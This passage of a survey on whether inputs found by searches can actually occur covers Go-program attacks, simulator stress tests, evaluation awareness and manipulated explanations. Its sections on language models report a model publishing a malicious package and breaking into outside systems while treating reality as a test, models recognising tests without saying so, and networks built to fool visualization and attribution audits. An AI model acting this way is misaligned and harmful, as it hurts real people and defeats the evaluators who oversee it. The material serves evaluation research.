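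In a five-by-five grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon, all of RACCER's states obeyed the rules because they came from the simulator, compared with 76% for the generator method of Huber and colleagues. More informatively, the agent chose the desired action in only 58% of the generator's states, while RACCER's filter guarantees 100%. The drawback is that RACCER returned no answer in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never take the desired action, so returning no answer was appropriate. In the other 43, the search failed.

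Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 153 people online, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw explanations from one method and predicted what two agents would do in new states. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the other group, a significant difference. They were no better at choosing which agent suited a given preference, such as keeping costs low (53.2% against 58.6%). Both groups saw only realistic counterfactual states, so the improvement in prediction cannot be due to removing impossible ones. It may come from the shorter or more typical paths. The study therefore supports RACCER as a whole but does not show how much reachability contributes.

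### Two attacks on a Go program

Two studies of the board game Go show what changes when a search must reach a position by playing moves. Both attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search improves both by looking ahead.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The team then blocked KataGo's early passes and trained again. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at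 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million.

The opponent does not play well in general, and amateurs beat it, but people can learn its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

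The researchers also used these positions to study the network's internals, comparing its activations on a board with a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed clearly, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Later training on ring positions altered the same channels in a similar way. These findings narrow the search for the error's cause but do not explain the error.

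In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues started from positions in recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones. They counted a stone as meaningless if KataGo, using 800 search steps, estimated that it changed the chance of winning by at most ten percentage points compared with passing. The attack succeeded on a game if some altered position made the program misjudge its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, or play a move that reduced that chance by at least as much.

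With two stones, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of games against the bare networks of four programs. Against KataGo with 50 search steps, it made the program misjudge its chances in 58% of games and choose a losing move in 68%. A game counted as a success if the attack worked on any one of its altered positions, which numbered about 600,000 on average. The figures therefore show that positions that cause these errors exist near most games, but not how common they are.

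Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could recognize all the bad moves by bare networks, but only 70% of those by programs that looked ahead.

Every added stone is a legal move, so some pair of players could reach each altered position. But KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just passed or played a pointless stone. Wang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. In the terms used for other agents, the positions are reachable but off-policy. Lan and colleagues found that the history also contributed to the errors, because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's suggestions over the original and a reordered history, the attack's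 success rate against the bare network fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, but only from 100% to 89% with two.

Wang and colleagues showed that an opponent can make KataGo lose from an empty board. Lan and colleagues showed that irrelevant stones can change the network's judgement of a position. That finding holds even if KataGo never reaches such positions by itself, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer it there. Their positions matter more when people use KataGo to analyse games, as they commonly do, because the game records contain moves that KataGo would never have chosen. Conversely, ordinary opponents rarely use the ring attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in the years since KataGo's release.

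KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attack then won none of 50 games against a later network with 32 search steps. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a different exploit that beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at 512 steps. A new ring attack won 56% of games against a network from May 2024 at 65,536 steps. Each defence made the known attack much weaker, but a new search against the defended program still found reachable positions where the program failed.

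### Missing gradients, rare events and simulator errors

Ordinary simulators provide no gradients to guide the search. Learned differentiable simulators, such as the one Chiswick and colleagues trained, provide them but add their own errors. Corso and colleagues compare the alternatives. General-purpose optimizers need only a score for each run, but the number of possible event sequences grows exponentially with their length. Path planners build a tree of states and reuse its branches, which usually requires restarting the simulator from a chosen state or replaying a path exactly. Reinforcement learning handles long runs and randomness better, but it can need many runs and its training can be unstable.

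Rare events take more computation to find. The lunar lander that Delecki and colleagues tested fails about once in 1.8 million random runs, and their two billion reference runs took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. DiFS needed only 100,000 runs because its score measured how close each run came to a failure. A neuron may provide no such signal. If its value changes only when three unrelated things coincide, partial matches give the search no guidance, as with multi-token passwords in language models.

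An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. In 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The $3/N$ bound for events missing from a recording also holds for random sampling in a simulator, but not for a guided search, which does not draw its runs from the natural distribution. Corso and colleagues describe a practical rule for ending the search when additional runs hardly extend the range of states covered. That shows the search has stopped making progress, but it may never have entered some regions.

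How closely the simulator matches the world depends on the application. For a Go program or a CoinRun agent, the simulator can be the environment itself. For aircraft and cars it is a model, which can be wrong about how likely events are or about their consequences. Wrong probabilities can make a path look too likely or too unlikely. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft. The simulator left out the earlier warnings that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so such manoeuvres should be even rarer than the model predicts. The adaptive stress testing model treats disturbances at different steps as independent, so it makes a constant error to one side look extremely rare, even though a badly calibrated sensor makes that error all the time.

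An error in how the simulator computes the consequences of actions and events is worse, because it can make an impossible state look reachable. An unreachable starting state can cause the same problem. In one of their encounters, Lee and colleagues were unsure how the aircraft could have reached their initial positions, so replaying the path shows only what would happen from those positions. Warner and colleagues did not explore the gap between simulation and reality, so it is unknown whether their collisions would happen to a real truck.

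A search tends to exploit errors in a simulator, just as it exploits errors in a prior. If an error in the physics can throw a car sideways, triggering it may be the easiest way to cause a collision. These errors are easier to catch than a generator's, because a person can replay the path and find the step where the car jumps.

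## Checking that a found input can occur and is taken as real

A search over actions returns a path that anyone can replay. Most other searches return only an input, such as a generated frame or optimized text, and don't show whether it can occur. The table lists five ways to check this, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a path from a permitted start | The state is reachable, if the simulator is accurate | This path does not lead there, but another might |
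| Decode the input into state variables and test them against the rules | The input breaks none of the rules tested | The input is impossible, if the decoding and the rule are correct |
| Put the agent in the nearest reachable state | The behaviour does not need the impossible part of the input | The impossible part mattered, or the substitute lost the real cause |
| Compare the input with recorded states | Something similar has occurred | The input is new, so it may be rare or impossible |
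| Compute a likelihood score | The score is normal for real data | The score is unusual for real data |

### Replaying the path

A replay should reproduce the path to the found input as well as the final picture. The researcher restores the starting state and the random seed, lets the environment compute each observation and the agent update its memory, and compares the target score with the one the search reported. If the path came from a learned simulator, the replay has to run in the real environment.

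One replay isn't enough if the seed doesn't control every chance event. In RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic run each sequence of actions ten times. A path that works with probability $q$ succeeds in all ten runs with probability $q^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ falls below 0.74. Ten successes therefore can't rule out a path that fails a quarter of the time.

The researcher has to let the agent choose the actions to find out whether it would take the path by itself. RACCER's fidelity score instead uses a softmax to turn the agent's value estimates into probabilities. For two actions valued at 1.0 and 0.9, it gives about 52% and 48%. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action never takes the second one, so a path can score fairly well on fidelity and still be off-policy.

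### Testing the input against the rules

A researcher who has no path to the input can translate it into state variables, such as the agent's speed and the positions of the objects in a CoinRun frame, and test these against rules. The most useful rules are invariants, which are conditions that hold at every permitted start and that no transition can break. By induction, an invariant holds in every reachable state, so violating one proves that an input is impossible, which none of the other checks can do.

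In the key-and-door world, the condition $d \le k$ holds at the start (0, 0). Picking up the key raises $k$, and the door opens only when $k$ is already 1, so every action preserves the condition. The agent therefore cannot reach the state (0, 1), which violates it. If a caretaker sometimes leaves the door open before the episode begins, the condition fails at one of the permitted starts and the proof no longer works.

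An input that passes the checks may still be impossible, because lists of rules are rarely complete. For example, no chess game can reach the opening position with White's king and queen swapped, because White's pawns haven't moved and neither piece could have left its square. A checker that only counts pieces and looks for any on forbidden squares would still accept the position.

The translation can also go wrong. For a frame drawn by a generator, the researcher usually needs a network to read off the state variables, and its output can be wrong with high confidence when the frame is unfamiliar. A frame with one solid enemy and one faint one may be decoded as a normal scene with a single enemy. A good safeguard is to redraw the decoded state with the game's own graphics and compare the two frames. Anything missing from the new drawing, such as the faint enemy, was not in the decoded state.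 If the agent responds differently to the new drawing, the pixels that differ between the frames were at least partly responsible for its original response.

### Moving to the nearest reachable state

An impossible input may still point to behaviour that occurs in possible states. The state (0, 1) has two reachable neighbours that differ from it in one variable. The neuron $a$ has an activation of 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), where the activation is half of what the search found. To test whether the neuron responds to an open door, the researcher should use (1, 1), because the door is still open there. The door is closed in (0, 0), so we would learn little about an open door from the zero activation.

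The nearest input for advising a user is the one that takes the fewest actions to reach, as in RACCER, but for testing what caused the behaviour it is the one with the fewest changed variables.

This check also needs a baseline. If a CoinRun agent jumps in 40% of all frames, a jump in the substitute state is weak evidence that the search found a cause of the jump. A better test compares the agent's behavior in the substitute state with its behavior in other reachable states that lack the suspected cause. The researcher can also let the agent keep playing from the substitute state, or set aside the found input and watch ordinary play, as Rupprecht and colleagues did to confirm that their Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen.

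### Comparing with recorded states

A researcher who can't place the agent in a chosen state can search recordings for something close to the input. But pixel difference is a poor measure of closeness. Deleting a four-pixel ball from a Pong frame changes four pixels, while moving a two-pixel-wide paddle up by three pixels changes twelve. An impossible frame, with no ball during a rally, can therefore be closer to a recorded frame than another legitimate frame is. The problem is worse in CoinRun, where the character stays in the centre and a single step can shift all the scenery.

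Distances between decoded state variables avoid this problem, as long as the variables include everything that matters. Using the agent's internal activations instead is risky, because an agent that overlooks pedestrians may have nearly the same activations with and without a person in the road. The two scenes would then count as almost identical.

A researcher can set aside some recorded episodes, measure how far their frames lie from the nearest frame in the remaining episodes, and compare the found input's distance with those. An input further away than 99% of the held-out frames is unusual, but it may still be possible, because a rare hazard would also be far from the other recordings.

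### Why a likelihood score is the weakest check

Rejecting inputs that have low probability under a generative model can fail badly as a check on whether they can occur. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They saw the same problem in several types of model.

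Part of the explanation is that house-number images have a similar average to the training images but vary less around it. If the two kinds of data have the same mean, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

where $p$ is the model, $p^*$ the training data, $q$ the foreign data, $\Sigma$ the covariance of each, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean. Near a peak of $p$, $H$ is negative. If the foreign data vary less, the difference of covariances is negative too, and the result is positive.

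An input can have a high probability density and still almost never occur. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, vectors with half the usual spread in every direction have an average log-density that is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.75 = 37.5$ higher than usual, a factor of about $10^{16}$ in density, but the Gaussian almost never produces a vector that short. Similarly, an impossible game frame may score well because it is plain. For example, removing the player from the screen leaves more uniform background, which is easy to predict.

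Later methods correct for this in different ways. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the data and subtract its score:

$$\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

Both models learn the general statistics of the background, so these largely cancel out. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2020), by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, replaces the second model with an ordinary image compressor, so that an image no longer scores higher just for being plain. In a follow-up to their first paper, Nalisnick and colleagues flag a batch of inputs if its average likelihood is too low or too high. This is less useful for a single suspicious frame, whose score can be normal by chance.

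Even a perfect model would not remove the difficulty, because a probability density depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If we store the brightness of each pixel on a logarithmic scale, the density of each image changes by a factor that depends on the image. Two images can therefore swap places in the ranking even though no event has become more or less likely. The corrected scores also do not account for the game's rules. They can help a researcher decide which of a thousand candidates to examine first, and cross-entropy, as a measure of fluency, can do the same for text.

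### What an unsuccessful search proves

Sometimes a search finds nothing, and the researcher would like to conclude that the state does not occur. Suppose the event has probability $p$ in each run. The chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If an event is missing from a recording of $N$ runs, its probability per run is therefore at most about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs the limit is 0.1%, so an agent that then runs for 100,000 episodes could still meet the event about 100 times. The runs must be independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one episode do not count as 3,000 runs.

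The bound applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled. If no sequence of events is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in the test, the upper bound on the rate in use is $3w/N$. Suppose a caretaker leaves the door open in 1% of test episodes but 10% of episodes after release. Then $w$ is 10, and 3,000 clean test episodes only show that the rate in use is below 1%. If the test never starts with an open door, $w$ is infinite and no number of test runs can bound the rate in use.

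A search can also miss an event that is in its data. If it recognizes only a share $s$ of the cases, the limit becomes $3/(sN)$. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a missed incident. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access for break-ins to outside systems, and reported three incidents. The AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others of similar severity.

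### When a language model suspects a test

A context that a language-model agent could encounter can still give misleading results, because the model may treat it as a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term evaluation invariance to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which is what testers would like.

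The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

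A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic had a judge model score audits of Mythos 5.2 using readings of its internal activations. According to cheema, the judge linked awareness of the test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

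A model that doesn't mention being tested doesn't necessarily take the scenario as real. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

The $3/N$ bound can be much weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, which would normally put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, and it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 runs are informative. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is then about 7%. This is a worst case, since the AISI figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 holds back when it suspects a test.

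### When a language model treats reality as a test

The opposite happened in the four incidents Anthropic described in September 2026. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

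Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Checking realism on single observations would therefore have given almost the opposite result to checking it on the whole history.

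The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from the edited version, which is the text equivalent of moving to a nearby state. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Anthropic warns that the model may partly have been continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript.

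A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak grounds for dismissing its behaviour. Anthropic relied on such statements when it first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, an interpretation it later withdrew. AISI had a similar case in its own tests, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

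### Making test scenarios more realistic

In many safety tests, one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measure how convincing such scenarios are with a realism win rate. They show a copy of the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and count how often it ranks the test transcript as more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested give a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, while this prompted comparison is probably closer to an upper bound.

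Their first method, critique refinement, uses more computation for every step of the scenario. The simulating model drafts a step, a copy of the tested model criticizes anything that looks artificial, and the simulating model revises the draft. The copy then chooses the more realistic version. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran four of these chains in parallel, with two revisions each, and kept the winning version.

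| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary test | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement is clear, but every model could still usually pick out the test. The same model supplied both the criticism and the final ranking, so some of the gain may reflect its particular idea of realism. The scenarios also drifted from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, their score for following the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The model's measured misbehaviour fell too, partly because the realistic versions no longer combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact. That combination had prompted GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Revising for realism, like using a generative prior, favours ordinary inputs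 and so can remove the rare situation the researcher wanted to study.

The second method runs the tested model inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its requests so the simulating model can still control what the tested model sees. In coding scenarios, this method raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant.

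A model may become suspicious because the task is strange or because the environment is badly simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by recreating ordinary tasks from real usage, so that only the environment was artificial. Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated this with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Even the better of their two methods stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so unusual tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

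### Replaying real usage

Replaying real conversations avoids inventing most of the scenario. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

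To measure realism, GPT-5.2 classified complete transcripts as tests or real traffic. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" often revealed that the traditional evaluations were tests. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are encouraging but do not prove that the two are indistinguishable, because GPT-5.2 judged each transcript separately.

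The replays also helped to predict behaviour after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

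The replayed histories are slightly off-policy because an older model wrote the earlier replies. To check how much this mattered, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the replay environment had matched the real one exactly, so most of the worst errors came from differences between the two.

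Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a new action needs a new tool result, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session. It picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. This test is easier than the one Ahlqvist and colleagues used, because both endings follow the same real history.

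Outside evaluators rarely have such logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses public conversations as a substitute. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when replaying a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replays can only begin from situations users have already created, and finding rare ones requires very large samples. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or $3/N$ with $N$ = 100,000 conversations. They still consider constructed stress tests crucial for rarer and more extreme cases.

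## When explanations from impossible inputs mislead

The main argument against relying on impossible inputs, even though a network responds to them, is that two networks can agree on every state an agent can reach and differ on other inputs. The agent would act identically with either network, but a method that queries them on impossible inputs can explain that behaviour in two different ways.

We can prove this in the key-and-door world with two neurons, $a = 2d - k$ and $b = 2kd - k$, where $k$ is 1 if the agent has the key and $d$ is 1 if the door is open. Both neurons have activations of 0, −1 and 1 in the reachable states $(k, d)$ = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but in the impossible state (0, 1), $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0.

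An unconstrained search returns (0, 1) for neuron $a$ and (1, 1) for neuron $b$, so $a$ appears to detect an open door without a key and $b$ an open door with a key. A search restricted to reachable states returns (1, 1) for both.

The neurons differ by $a - b = 2d(1-k)$, which is zero whenever the door is shut or the agent has the key. Similar additions exist for any network. Pick an impossible input $x'$, and let $h$ be a function that is 1 at $x'$ and 0 at every other input. Then

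$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,h(x)$$

agrees with $f$ on every reachable input, whatever the value of $c$. Once $c$ is large enough, a search that finds the true maximum of $g$ returns $x'$. In principle, then, a free search could return any impossible input at all without any difference in what the agent does.

Gradient methods have this problem even when they start from a reachable state. At (1, 1), the derivative with respect to $k$ is −1 for $a$ and +1 for $b$, so having the key seems to lower $a$ and raise $b$. But a gradient measures how a neuron responds to tiny changes in the input, and the inputs those changes would produce here, such as $k = 0.9$, never occur.

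This proves that such pairs of networks exist, but not that anyone will meet them in practice.

### Networks built to give false visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks of this kind out of ordinary image classifiers. In the last layer of Inception-V1, take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a visualization search, and wired the three into a new unit $A$. Its activation is in effect

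$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - ME) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - M(1-E)\big)$$

where $M$ is a large constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, the first term vanishes, and $A$ equals $F$. During a search, $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, so the gradient comes only from the donut unit. The visualization shows a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

The classifier's task is easy because a search starts from noise and ends at a synthetic image, neither of which looks like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. When the team gave every unit in the last layer the visualization of some other unit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced $D$ with a filter that contained a fixed picture, the visualizations showed the *Mona Lisa*.

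A second construction adds "silent" units to a ResNet-50 network and needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the silent units stay at zero until the activation passes the natural range, then dominate the gradient. With these units added, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

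Geirhos and colleagues concede that such sabotage may rarely be a realistic threat. They imagine a company that wants to mislead a regulator who uses a standard visualization method with fixed settings. The circuit would also fail if a constrained search produced images that $E$ classified as natural, because $A$ would then equal $F$ and the search would produce images of feathers.

### Visualizations of ordinary networks

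The more practical question is whether unmodified networks also process visualizations differently from real images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1. For each class, they made a visualization of that class's unit in the last layer, fed it through the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that photographs of two different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1.

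The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualization of "cat" produced activations about as different from those for cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. Melamed and colleagues found a comparable difference between nonsense prompts and ordinary text in language models.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing and a photograph can show the same animal in different colours and textures. But earlier research had found that many of the middle and later layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain those parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This is a fair conclusion about the path through the network, but the test does not determine whether the visualization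 still shows some feature that the unit uses. A researcher could run the same check on an agent by comparing the activations from a found input with those from real frames that strongly activate the same unit.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that reports only extremes. If a researcher knows which inputs minimize and maximize a function, and its values there, guessing the midpoint of those two values for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. No way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a better guess for neural networks in general, or even for functions known to be monotonic or convex.

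Restricting the search to reachable states doesn't remove this limit. The reachable extremes of neuron $a$ are −1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), but they don't determine its activation at (0, 0), where the agent spends 60% of its time. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and many real units may be more predictable.

### Hiding reliance on race or gender

While visualization describes what drives a unit in general, attribution methods explain a single decision by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. LIME, one popular method, adds random noise to a case's features and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP replaces some features with values from other cases and calculates each feature's contribution from the changes in output. Both methods create combinations of features that no real case has.

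Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used these combinations to disguise discrimination. Their classifier has the form

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule $f$ decides by race or gender alone, and $\psi$ decides by harmless features. To choose between them, the team trained a detector to tell real cases from perturbed ones. They tried this on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), on statistics about crime in American communities, and on German loan applications. These are the results with one harmless feature:

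| Data | LIME no longer ranks race or gender first | SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first | Decisions that match $f$, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as $f$ on every held-out case, so they are a clean example of the agreement argument. The evidence from SHAP is weaker. In the community data, the disguise always worked, but the classifier changed a quarter of the decisions it was supposed to preserve.

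With gradient explanations, the agreement can be exact. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores applicants by $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$. The gradient of this score reveals the discrimination. Now suppose the bank also records taxes, which are always 40% of income, and adds the term

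$$1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}).$$

Suppose we add the term 400 × income − 1000 × taxes to a model that scores applicants. If taxes are always 40% of income, the term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient for gender, income and taxes goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. If the data vary in only $d$ of $D$ possible directions, training determines the gradient in those $d$ directions and leaves it free in the others. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the original on all the data and whose gradient, after suitable scaling of both, has a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ from the target. In experiments on three image datasets, the team retrained networks until their explanations displayed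 the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2%.

Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data manifold. In the loan example, this gives roughly (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both versions, so gender dominates again. For images, they found the permitted directions using either a point's nearest neighbours or the Jacobian of a decoder, the same matrix that limits a search in a generator's latent space. The decoder method took about 48 hours on four GPUs for one dataset of small photographs. It also has no direct equivalent in the key-and-door world, where states are isolated points and no direction allows a small step.

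### Metrics that fail in the same way

A common test of an explanation changes the features it ranks highest and measures how far the output moves. A related test changes the lowest-ranked features, which should have little effect. But both tests query the model on altered inputs, where a manipulated model behaves differently.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, rebuilt the attack of Slack and colleagues and tested whether such metrics scored the true explanation, which named race or gender, higher than false ones that named a decoy. Across ten manipulated models, the metric that changes important features failed three times and the metric that changes unimportant features failed seven times, a combined error rate of 50%.

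Their own metric, AXE, made no errors. For each case, it finds the real cases that are most similar in the features the explanation ranks highest, ignoring all other features, and checks whether the model's outputs on those cases predict its output on the original one. It never creates a new input. But any feature that predicts the output scores well, so AXE could also give a high score to an explanation that named a close stand-in for race.

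Explanations can disagree without anyone manipulating the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$, and compares the models

$$f_1 = \beta x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The bracket is zero for every series that can occur, so the models' outputs always match. All four gradient methods in the test gave $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_1$ and 0.20 to 0.25 under $f_3$. The paper counts the nonzero scores as errors because $x_2$ already fixes the output. But $x_1$ also fixes $x_2$, so by the same reasoning $x_2$ would have no effect either. A sounder criticism is that the methods gave different explanations for two models that behave identically.

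The way a researcher alters an input also matters for ordinary networks. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compared pairs of images that differ in one factor, such as the background, by gradually revealing both images and tracking the difference in the network's output. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the difference between the complete images barely changed, while the response for pairs whose complete images gave nearly the same output more than quadrupled. Lei You cautions that this response may have causes other than unnatural inputs, such as uncertainty near a decision boundary.

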